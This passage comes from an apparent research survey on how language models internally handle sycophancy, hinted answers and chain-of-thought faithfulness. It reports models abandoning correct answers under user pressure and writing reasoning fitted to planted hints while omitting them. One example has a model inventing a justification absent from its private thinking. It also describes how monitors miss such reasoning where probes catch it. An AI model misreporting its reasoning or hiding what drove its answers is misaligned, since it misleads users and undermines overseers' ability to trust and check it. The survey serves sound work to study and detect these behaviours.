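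*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. It compares probes on the model's internal state just before the answer with four classifiers that saw only the question and information about it, such as its topic. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe predicted correctness more accurately than the best of these classifiers, by 25 percentage points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's advantage was at most 3 points on a new set of factual questions.

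Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gained only about 6 points on PopQA. Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal. Most of the gain remained when Kazei left out refusals, so the probe wasn't only detecting that the model was about to refuse. But Kazei didn't train a probe on another model's state to predict Llama's errors, so some of the gain could come from information about the question that the text classifiers missed.

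### Five controls for a claim of unused knowledge

To claim that a model holds knowledge it doesn't use, researchers need to rule out several simpler explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A strong classifier that reads the question and any visible answer | The probe recognises difficulty, length or wording |
| A probe on another model's internal state | The probe recognises something about the question that any capable model represents |
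| Tasks that the probe has not seen | The probe has learned the peculiarities of one dataset |
| The model's own answer margin | The information already reaches the output scores |
| An intervention with a matched control | Any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect |

The other-model control applies mainly to probes that predict a particular model's errors. It is less useful for probes that detect a fact, because two models can encode the same fact. Villuri and colleagues read whether conclusions were valid from the states of a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, with an AUROC of 0.990. That result doesn't weaken the evidence that Qwen3-0.6B also registered validity.

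Testing a probe on tasks it wasn't trained on can show that it has learned the wrong thing. When Kazei moved probes between three sets of questions without retraining them, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's did worse on average than that guess. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly reports that probes that learn to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones didn't consistently identify actual lies. A high score on the original task would have hidden these failures, and it could also hide them in probes meant to detect hint-driven or concealed answers.

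The usual matched control for an intervention is a random direction of the same length, as in some of the clinical steering tests. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control to check that its effects come from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the model. In Kazei's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a direction associated with refusal turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions of the same length. Kirin's most elaborate attempt to steer a model towards correct answers did no better than a random direction.

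Comparing against a random direction can't show why an intervention failed, because both directions may have no effect when the method is at fault. The direction that best separates two groups may also be a poor one for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, steering along the best-separating direction raised the rate of the intended behaviour from 0.132 to only 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530. Someone who had tried only the first direction might have concluded that the model didn't use the information.

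A claim that a model doesn't use some knowledge therefore also needs a case where the same method works. Kazei provides one for Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing along the refusal direction changed how the model began its answers, and pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into attempts to answer. Pushing along the correctness direction changed only a few borderline answers, and did so about equally in both directions. The refusal result makes it less likely that a faulty method explains the correctness result, though the model could still use information about correctness in a form that one direction doesn't capture.

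## Correct answers abandoned when the user disagrees

Sycophancy occurs when a model agrees with a user's claim that it would reject on a neutral prompt. It is a good way to study abandoned knowledge because researchers can ask the same question with and without the claim, and so learn what the model answers without pressure from the user. Researchers disagree about what happens to that answer inside the model when it agrees with the user instead.

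Wang and colleagues tested seven models from different families, most with about seven billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of four-option questions covering 57 academic subjects. They added a sentence from the user to each question, such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

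These rates overstate how often the models abandoned a correct answer, because they include questions a model would have got wrong anyway. Random guessing would still match the user's option a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues made a stricter count for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the seven models. They included only science, medicine and engineering questions that the model answered correctly both before and after they swapped two of the options. At least one wrong opinion changed its answer on 32.8% of these questions.

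The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Wang and colleagues had the user pose as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, and agreement varied by no more than 4.4% within any model. Grammatical person mattered more. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion came from the user ("I believe") than when it came from a third person with the same credentials ("they believe").

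### What the explanations predict

We still need to explain what happens to the correct answer and why a user's unsupported claim has so much influence. As in the Sydney example, the claim may prevent the correct answer from forming, it may outweigh the evidence against it, or some component may suppress the correct answer. Blocking the claim, removing the evidence or disabling the component can help distinguish these possibilities. The table gives two explanations for the claim's influence.

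| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model seeks the user's approval | The claim has less influence if someone else makes it, or if the user won't see the reply |
| The model updates on any claim it reads | Claims from other sources also change the answer, especially if the sources seem reliable |

Answers to the two questions can be combined. For example, a model might treat the user's claim as evidence, and that evidence might prevent the correct answer from forming.

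### The correct answer never takes the lead

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which the user's option wins. For each option x, they converted the lens's logit l_x into a decision score:

decision score of x = (l_x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 6, 1 and 5, then B scores 1 and D scores (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8.

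In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct option nor the user's option is strongly favoured, whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct option pulls ahead on the neutral prompt, and the user's option pulls ahead on the prompt with the opinion.

When the user's opinion is present, the model never strongly favours the correct option. *When Truth Is Overridden* says in its discussion of the curves that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging, although its title suggests that the right answer forms first and is then overridden.

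The decision score doesn't depend on the overall size of the logits. If all four logits in the example were a hundred times smaller, the scores would be the same, even though the model would barely prefer any option. The curves also summarise many questions, so they could fail to show a minority in which the correct answer briefly led.

Patching can show where the user's opinion takes effect, but Wang and colleagues patched Llama only at layer 32, its last. Copying in the state from the neutral prompt reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%. The last layer's state is one step from the logits, so this is close to swapping one finished answer for another.

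### Three prompts that separate an opinion from an answer

Chen and colleagues patched Llama at every layer and added a control prompt in which the answer changes for a legitimate reason. In their example, the correct answer is helium, option D.

| Prompt | What it contains | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and four options | D, helium |
| Opinion | The same, plus "I believe the answer is (B)" | B, hydrogen |
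| Label-swapped | No opinion, but helium and hydrogen exchange letters | B, helium |

The model's answer changes from D to B on both altered prompts, but only one of them contains an opinion. If patching a layer restores D in both runs, that layer probably helps select an answer. If patching restores D only in the run with the opinion, the layer holds information specific to the opinion.

The researchers copied the state at the final token position from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, the patch had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens also showed all four options near 25% until layer 16, so Llama seems to retrieve its answer from layer 17 onwards. But in the opinion run, the patch began to restore D around layer 12. The final position therefore holds information that will decide the answer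 several layers before any answer is visible there.

Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same order, with retrieval beginning after layers 17 and 27 respectively.

### Heads that carry the opinion

To find the source of this early information, Chen and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time. Late heads that had a large effect in the label-swapped run also had a large effect in the opinion run, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers call these answer retrieval heads. A few earlier heads, which they call opinion heads, had an effect only in the opinion run.

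Probes on the opinion heads could identify the option the user had named but were poor at identifying the correct answer. Probes on the retrieval heads could identify the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run. The retrieval heads therefore seem to work the same way in both runs, with the opinion changing which option they retrieve.

The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user named more than the option's content. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. The output of a retrieval head made the first question's answer considerably more likely, which suggests that it contained the answer. The output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect. A pointer would behave this way, because "the option the user named" refers to something different in another conversation.

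The heads also don't simply copy a letter or a word from the user's sentence. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", without using its name or letter, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten when the model wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, and when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one.

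Blocking the opinion restored most of the correct answers. The researchers had selected questions on which Llama always gave way, so its agreement rate started at 100%. When they replaced the outputs of four opinion heads with the same heads' outputs from the plain run, the rate fell to 13.5%. Replacing the outputs of ten heads reduced it to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Switching off a single head raised Llama's accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. Switching off the best single head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by 16 points in Mistral and about 18 in Gemma, where the signal was spread over more heads.

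This is good evidence that a stated opinion prevents the correct answer from forming, at least when the opinion strongly sways the model. For each question, the researchers used the wrong option that shifted the model most. With a less persuasive opinion, the correct answer might form and compete with the wrong one.

The experiments also do not show what happened to the evidence for helium. The model may have marked helium as correct at that option's position in the prompt, and the redirected retrieval heads may then have failed to fetch that information. In that case the model registered the evidence but did not use it, even though the answer never formed. Chen and colleagues read and patched only the final position. A probe at each option's position could test this explanation.

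### When the user only expresses doubt

The opinion heads can't point to the user's preferred answer if the user doesn't name one. So Chen and colleagues let the model answer correctly, then compared a reply that named another answer ("I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B).") with one that only pushed back ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each reply, they copied head outputs from the position just before the model's first answer into the position just before its second.

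Only four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same when the user pushed back as when the user named an option, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two cases was 0.27. Some heads that helped change the answer under pushback had the opposite effect when the user named an option. Probes could also decode the correct answer from several of these heads, so the researchers infer that the heads suppress it.

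Earlier interpretability research on GPT-2 described similar heads, called copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it has appeared earlier in the text. These heads can help a model avoid needless repetition. A similar mechanism could lower the score of the model's first answer when the user disagrees, since that answer is both a strong candidate and a recent part of the conversation.

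The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for opinion heads, partly because a patch measures only the difference between two states. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the correct answer's score before the pushback and 1 point after it. Restoring its earlier output would raise the score by 2 points. The patch would have the same effect if the head had gone from adding 1 point to subtracting 1, but only then would the head be suppressing the correct answer rather than supporting it less.

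The probe result might also mean that the heads encode the model's previous reply, not whether it was true. The test used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the correct answer was always the one already given. Repeating the test on questions that the model first got wrong would separate the two. If the heads then encoded the wrong answer and lowered its score, they would be suppressing a previous answer, whether or not it was right.

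Chen and colleagues did not ablate the pushback heads. The evidence of suppression would be much stronger if switching these heads off raised the correct answer's score above its level in the unmodified run. The result also comes from few models. Pushback changed 38.6% of Llama's answers, 10.7% of Mistral's and 0.8% of Gemma's. Gemma's low rate left 12 usable examples, too few to analyse. The published probe results for these heads are from Llama.

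### A signal that the claim is false

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that a model registers the user's mistake and then overrides it. Pandey compared attention heads across two tasks in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

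For each task, he ranked heads by how much their average output differed between false and true claims:

importance = ‖average output for false claims − average output for true claims‖

Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads. Of the top 15 heads for one task, 13 were also in the top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads.

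Pandey calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", but says the term refers to an internal signal separating true from false statements and doesn't imply intent. He also tested seven models under explicit instructions to lie, and between 25% and 74% of the top heads for that task were also top heads for sycophancy. The overlap suggests that the tasks share machinery for assessing claims, but it doesn't show that a sycophantic model is lying.

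Switching off the thirteen shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Those heads were helping the model resist. But the rise comes from runs in which the model had originally disagreed, so it shows only that the signal works when the model resists. Showing that the signal was outweighed when the model gave way would require removing it from the 28% of runs that were already sycophantic and measuring whether the model favoured agreement even more strongly.

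Results from a different model, Qwen3-8B, are better evidence that the signal is present during agreement. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in the held-out set. A probe trained to distinguish its internal states for false and true user claims also separated false from true statements about other facts, with an AUROC of 0.85. Since the model nearly always agreed, the probe must have learned this signal from runs in which the model accepted false claims.

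However, Qwen3-8B may have been favouring one reply rather than deferring to the user. Its accuracy on the true-or-false task was 50%, the same as guessing if half the statements are true. Qwen3-0.6B favoured one reply on the logic questions, answering YES to every one. Asking "Am I wrong?" instead would help to tell deference from a habit of saying yes. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen3-8B reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of its effect in Gemma, so the heads don't play the same role in every model.

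Pandey also reports a logit-lens pattern that he interprets as the model reaching the right answer and then overriding it. At each layer, he measured how much more strongly the model favoured disagreement in runs where it resisted than in runs where it gave way. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the final layer.

This is weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the resisting runs lean towards disagreement by 15 at layer 19 and by 6 at the final layer, while the sycophantic runs lean towards agreement by 5 and then by 3. The gap between them shrinks from 20 to 9 even though the sycophantic runs never favour the right answer. The curve for the sycophantic runs alone would be more informative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap didn't peak midway through the layers.

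His comparison of models before and after further training is more persuasive. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B reduced agreement with false claims from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. He also trained Mistral-7B on pairs of better and worse replies until its agreement rate fell from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on the sycophancy task detected false statements about as well after Mistral's further training as before. Training seems to have changed how the models responded to the signal, without creating or removing it.

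These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because the prompts set different tasks. "Am I correct?" requires the model to judge a claim, while a four-option question requires it to retrieve an answer. A model could register that "hydrogen" looks wrong but never retrieve "helium", because the user's opinion redirects its retrieval. Applying Pandey's probe to the multiple-choice prompts would test this. Chen and colleagues point out that his method finds heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. The heads it finds probably respond to truth, and it could easily miss heads that carry an opinion whether it is right or wrong.

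### Whose claim it is

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that research on sycophancy has put too much emphasis on the user. Models routinely revise their answers in response to new information in a prompt, which the researchers call in-context updating. In their view, sycophancy occurs when this process gives too much weight to an unsupported claim.

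In one study, researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied only the source of that sentence. Models changed some answers for every source. They changed far more when the sentence was attributed to experts, reference works or independent sources that agreed with each other than when it was attributed to the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt listed its past accuracy as 90% than when it listed 50% or 20%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually followed the more credible source.

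Models mostly weight claims by how reliable the source seems, as the updating account predicts. But the user had more influence than a neutral third party, such as a friend who had also tried the question. The first-person effect that Wang and colleagues found is consistent with this. Reliability alone doesn't explain the user's greater influence, because a user's bare opinion is no better supported than a friend's.

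The two studies tested different things, which may explain why their findings on expertise seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues varied the credentials that users claimed for themselves, and used small models. Shapira and colleagues compared an ordinary user with an outside expert, and used much more capable models. Running both kinds of prompt on the same models would show which difference matters.

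Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers to please someone who is watching. In one condition, the prompt stated that the user would see the reply. In the other, it stated that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both. The researchers checked that the models understood the difference by using separate questions and a points game in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply.

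This counts against the idea that a model works out, in each conversation, whether agreeing will win approval. The habit could still have come from approval, because a model rewarded often enough for agreeing during training might keep doing so when the user can't see the reply. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which may have reduced any effect of whether the user could see the reply.

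Chen and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained as an assistant, replacing the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the finished assistant. With matching wording, the assistant's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the original model, while the retrieval heads were almost unchanged. The mechanism for following a stated answer therefore existed before any training on human approval, and later training strengthened it. Updating could explain where the mechanism comes from, and training for approval could explain part of its strength.

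### Weights shared with useful corrections

If sycophancy is a form of updating, a treatment for one should affect the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by setting 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B, out of billions in each. They chose the weights using examples in which the model gave way to an unsupported user, and scored each weight w by

score = −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. A high score predicts that deleting the weight will make the reply less likely. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and averaged the scores over 512 examples. None of the examples contained a claim from a reliable source.

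The table shows how far each kind of claim shifted the models' answers, in log-odds, before and after the deletion. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability to the combined probability of all the others. For doubt, the table shows how much the doubted answer's log-odds fell.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
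| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |

Deleting the weights made both models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept a correction from a reliable source. In Llama, the influence of correct information fell by 53% and the influence of the user's wrong answers fell by 35%. In Qwen, they fell by 25% and 42% respectively. General damage is unlikely to explain these changes, because performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to the original and deleting random weights of similar size left sycophancy almost unchanged.

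Repeating the selection with reliable-source examples picked out 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Fresh sycophancy examples picked out 85% and 70%, and a factual recall task only about 1%. The two behaviours share an important part of their mechanism, but the overlap is far from complete, so another part may be specific to the user.

The last row of the table is also relevant to the pushback heads. In Llama, the deletion reduced the effect of doubt by only 11%, even though half of the examples used to choose the weights involved doubt. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, bare doubt works through different components from a stated opinion. In Qwen, which they did not study, the effect of doubt fell by 39%, almost as much as the effect of a wrong assertion did.

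A model that abandons a correct answer under pushback may be updating on the user's doubt. "I don't think that's right" is weak evidence against the first answer, so a model that updated on it would lower that answer's score and turn to the next best. A head that lowered the score this way would be both suppressing the correct answer and updating on the user's doubt. The failure is giving too much weight to an objection that comes with no reason.

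When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also accepted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. Some of Opus 5's apparent independence may therefore be a general reluctance to change its answers, whoever makes the suggestion.

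### Agreement and praise

People also use "sycophancy" for flattery, which needn't involve any false claim. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each, they computed a difference-of-averages direction from replies with and without the behaviour.

The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to the two directions for agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but this fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering could also change one behaviour with little effect on the others. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected of the other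 behaviours changed by 1.0.

The weight deletions also suggest that factual sycophancy is separate from flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that deleting weights for factual sycophancy did not consistently affect flattering feedback or excessive validation of users' personal views. The opinion heads and the updating account should therefore not be taken to explain flattery.

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the directions for true and false agreement from examples that already contained the reply, so the split between them doesn't establish that a model registers a user's error while agreeing with it. The state after "18 − 12 = 5" may reflect an error that the model recognised only once it was in the text, much as signs of deception appeared in Opus 4.6 only after it had written "491". The steering results are stronger evidence that the difference can affect what the model writes. But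 on these simple questions the model almost never agreed with a false claim until the researchers steered it to, so the results don't show that ordinary sycophancy works the same way. On a harder set, where the model had agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, the steering was still selective, but less so.

Steering may reduce false agreement and leave true agreement alone without avoiding the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found. "True agreement" in the steering experiments meant confirming an answer the model already got right, such as 18 − 12 = 6. This didn't require the model to give up an answer it would otherwise have given, as accepting a correction does. A direct test would take questions the model gets wrong, supply the right answer from a reliable source, and measure how often the model accepts the correction while being steered away from false agreement.

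## Reasoning written to fit a supplied hint

Most of the sycophancy experiments recorded only which answer the model chose. A model that writes a chain of thought also produces an argument for its answer. In motivated reasoning, something other than that argument has already determined the answer, and the model writes the argument to support it. Researchers usually study this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "an expert indicates the answer is B", and comparing the model's replies with and without it.

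In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to recognise motivated reasoning from a model's internal state, in some cases before the model had written any of it.

### One question, with and without a hint

In one example, Qwen3-8B answered A to a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems. When the researchers added a tag to the prompt marking B as correct, the model answered B and gave reasoning for B that didn't mention the tag.

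Mirtaheri and Belkin gave the model each question without a hint, then with a hint for each option in turn. They labelled each hinted reply by comparing it with the unhinted one. The table illustrates this with a question the model answers with A without a hint. Only the second row comes from the real example.

| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Aligned |
| B | B | Motivated |
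| C | A | Resistant |
| D | C | None |

Replies like the one in the last row, where the model switches to an unhinted option, were uncommon. This is good evidence that the hints caused most of the switches, because if small changes in wording had caused them, more answers would have moved to unhinted options.

The labels don't depend on which option is correct. If A was wrong and B was right, the hint improved the answer, but the reply still counts as motivated. The "motivated" label therefore doesn't show that the model had any good evidence against the hint.

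### Hints, models and questions

The researchers used three kinds of hint. The sycophancy hint was a sentence reporting an expert's opinion. The consistency hint was an inserted earlier reply that appeared to come from the model and gave the hinted answer, followed by a request for the model to explain its reasoning. The metadata hint was the tag in the example above.

Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. Some of the consistency effect may come from the model following instructions, since asking it to explain its reasoning after it has apparently answered B in effect tells it to defend B.

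The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Gemma, the smallest, followed the hints most often. Besides ARC-Challenge, the questions came from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The models followed hints least often on algebra and much more often on common-sense questions. This makes sense if a finished calculation strongly supports one option, while everyday knowledge often leaves several plausible.

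For the sycophancy and metadata hints, the researchers dropped every reply whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". In most of the remaining cases, a reader of the reasoning would see no reference to the hint.

### A probe that learns which directions matter

The probes in earlier experiments mostly read a property along one direction. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a recursive feature machine, which can also learn curved boundaries. It predicts the label of a new internal vector x from its similarity to labelled vectors x_i:

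similarity(x, x_i) = exp(−√((x − x_i)ᵀ M (x − x_i)) / L)

prediction(x) = Σ_i α_i × similarity(x, x_i)

The numbers α_i are fitted to the training labels, L sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the matrix M determines how much a difference along each direction counts. After fitting the α_i, the method measures how steeply the prediction changes at each training vector and builds a new M from the average:

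new M = average of (slope)(slope)ᵀ

Suppose the prediction has a slope of 3 along one direction and 0.1 along another. The new M weights squared differences by about 9 along the first direction and about 0.01 along the second, so the second has almost no effect on the next fit. The researchers ran ten rounds of this and tested the probe on held-out questions.

It usually did better than a linear probe, especially on states from before the reasoning began, but the linear probe did better on Llama's states at the end of the reasoning.

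### What the probes detected

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes distinguished replies that would turn out to be motivated from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. This is well above chance but too low to rely on for individual replies.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then compared the probes with a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning and looks for problems. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and told it what the hint was. The comparison covered only replies that gave the hinted answer, so the task was to separate motivated replies from aligned ones. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor after reading all of it. A probe applied at the end did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. In the science example, the monitor classified Qwen's reply as uninfluenced by the hint, while the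 probe gave it a score of 0.954 for being motivated.

The researchers also trained probes to predict which option the prompt had hinted at. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert's opinion as the hint, a layer 20 probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

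The 99% is unsurprising, because the model had just read the hint. The 95% also needs careful interpretation, because in motivated and aligned replies the model is about to give the hinted option, so its internal state should favour that option anyway. Replies in which the model rejected the hint provide better evidence. In those replies, probes on Qwen and Gemma could still identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning.

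Attention heads can still fetch the hint from the prompt during the dip in the middle, so the dip doesn't mean that the model had lost it. Words in the middle of the reasoning also vary more from reply to reply than words at the start or end, which makes probing harder. Cutting off attention to the hint at different stages would show when the answer depends on it. If cutting it off only near the end brought back the original answer, that would show that the late return to the hint affects the outcome.

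### The evidence against the hint

The comparison with the GPT-5-nano monitor gave the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples of how one particular model responds to hints. The monitor had only its instructions and had to predict what a different model would have answered without the hint. A text classifier trained on the same labelled replies would be a fairer comparison, and in Kirin's study such a classifier did as well as the probe.

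A stronger monitor might succeed just by solving the questions, without detecting how the hint affected the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without hints. Each question is then asked four times, with a hint toward a different option each time. The model keeps its answer whenever the hint agrees with it, which gives 100 aligned replies, 80 of them correct. It follows half of the hints that disagree, which gives 150 motivated replies, only 10 of them correct. A monitor that flags a reply as motivated whenever the hinted option is wrong would catch 140 of the 150 motivated replies and wrongly flag 20 of the 100 aligned ones, for an AUROC of 0.87.

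The probe could be using the same shortcut. If so, it would be detecting a signal inside the model that the hinted option is wrong, which would be registered evidence against the answer the model went on to defend. But the probe could equally be detecting how strongly the hint influences the model, or how uncertain the model is about the question. The label only records whether the answer changed, so a high score doesn't show which of these the probe detects.

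A more direct test would be to train a probe on unhinted runs to read the model's preferred option, then apply it to the motivated runs. If the probe recovered A in the run where Qwen argued for B, the original answer would still have been present alongside the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover the hinted option, but not the answer that the hint displaced. The test might fail, because a user's stated opinion seems to have prevented Llama's correct answer from forming at all.

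The study also includes no intervention. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't know which features the probes rely on or whether those features help cause the behaviour.

### Early commitment outside multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions make it easy for a model to adopt a hint, since it only has to repeat a letter. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied maths and programming problems without answer options. They began the prompt with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer. They counted a correct reply as a shortcut if the model got the problem wrong without the hint.

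To find out when the model had settled on its answer, they cut the reasoning off after each step, had the model begin its answer there, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is about 0.24. A low value early in the reasoning means the model's choice is nearly fixed. In shortcut replies, confidence tended to be high from the first steps, while in other replies it rose gradually.

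A score based on this pattern detected shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.80 for two small Qwen models on maths, and 0.64 and 0.71 on programming. It did better than a GPT-4o monitor on maths, but on programming it was hardly better for one of the two models. The score uses the model's output probabilities rather than a trained probe, so it independently supports the idea of early commitment. But the results show little about overridden evidence, because the hints were always correct and the models couldn't solve these problems without them.

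Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own confidence after each step. For one model, these ratings detected shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.76 on maths but 0.33 on programming, which is worse than chance.

### When the model writes down the right answer

Some reasoning models first write private text, called thinking tokens, and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 12 open models. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a harder science test. The questions came with six kinds of misleading hints, including a professor's opinion, a leaked answer key and information about how a grader would score the reply.

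On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. It then wrote "But the answer key says C" and chose C, and the user saw only that letter.

As with answer thrashing, the written reasoning shows that the model registered the evidence it overrode. The hint outweighed that evidence, at least according to the model's own account. But the final answer contains no reasoning, so this is an omission rather than motivated reasoning.

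DeepSeek-R1 went further on a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, writing an argument to fit the hinted answer, D. In its thinking, it noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported B. In its answer, it defended D by claiming that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine and so leave fewer mineral deposits on the catheter, an explanation that appears nowhere in its thinking.

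Young found these patterns by reading just over 60 cases and does not report how often the models identified the right option in their thinking. Answering with only the letter was the most common pattern among models that left the hint out of their answers.

### Rates for twelve models

The study's large-scale figures are narrower, measuring only whether words related to the hint appeared. Young searched for these words in the thinking and answer text of the 10,506 replies in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer. They appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of replies, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer text in 0.5%.

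| Model | Replies giving the hinted wrong answer | Hint words only in the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 903 | 92.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1,018 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 565 | 84.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 998 | 43.7% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 925 | 36.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 635 | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 745 | 32.2% |
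| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

These rates don't measure concealment. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word, but for at least one kind of hint nearly all of its answers were a single letter, which can't mention a hint. The thinking typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, and the search terms include "consistent", "source" and "sequence", which also turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. For Step-3.5-Flash, 27% of the replies hit a length limit, which may have cut off some of the answers.

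The count also lacks a baseline without hints, so it includes questions where the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. In a separate paper, Young found that changing only the classifier can shift such measured rates by up to 30 percentage points.

The differences between kinds of hint are more informative, because every model saw all six. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of the replies mentioned it in both the thinking and the answer, and 38.7% only in the thinking. The thinking-only share was 62.7% for a leaked answer key and 72.2% for the model's own earlier answer. That last figure is hard to explain by models avoiding admitting to something improper, because there is nothing improper about using their own earlier answer.

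In Young's models, the thinking usually contained hint words. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested probes after removing replies that mentioned the hint. If Young's models are typical, the probes address a minority of cases, and reading the thinking would catch many of the others, though a probe may be the only warning for that minority.

### How reward for answers shapes reasoning

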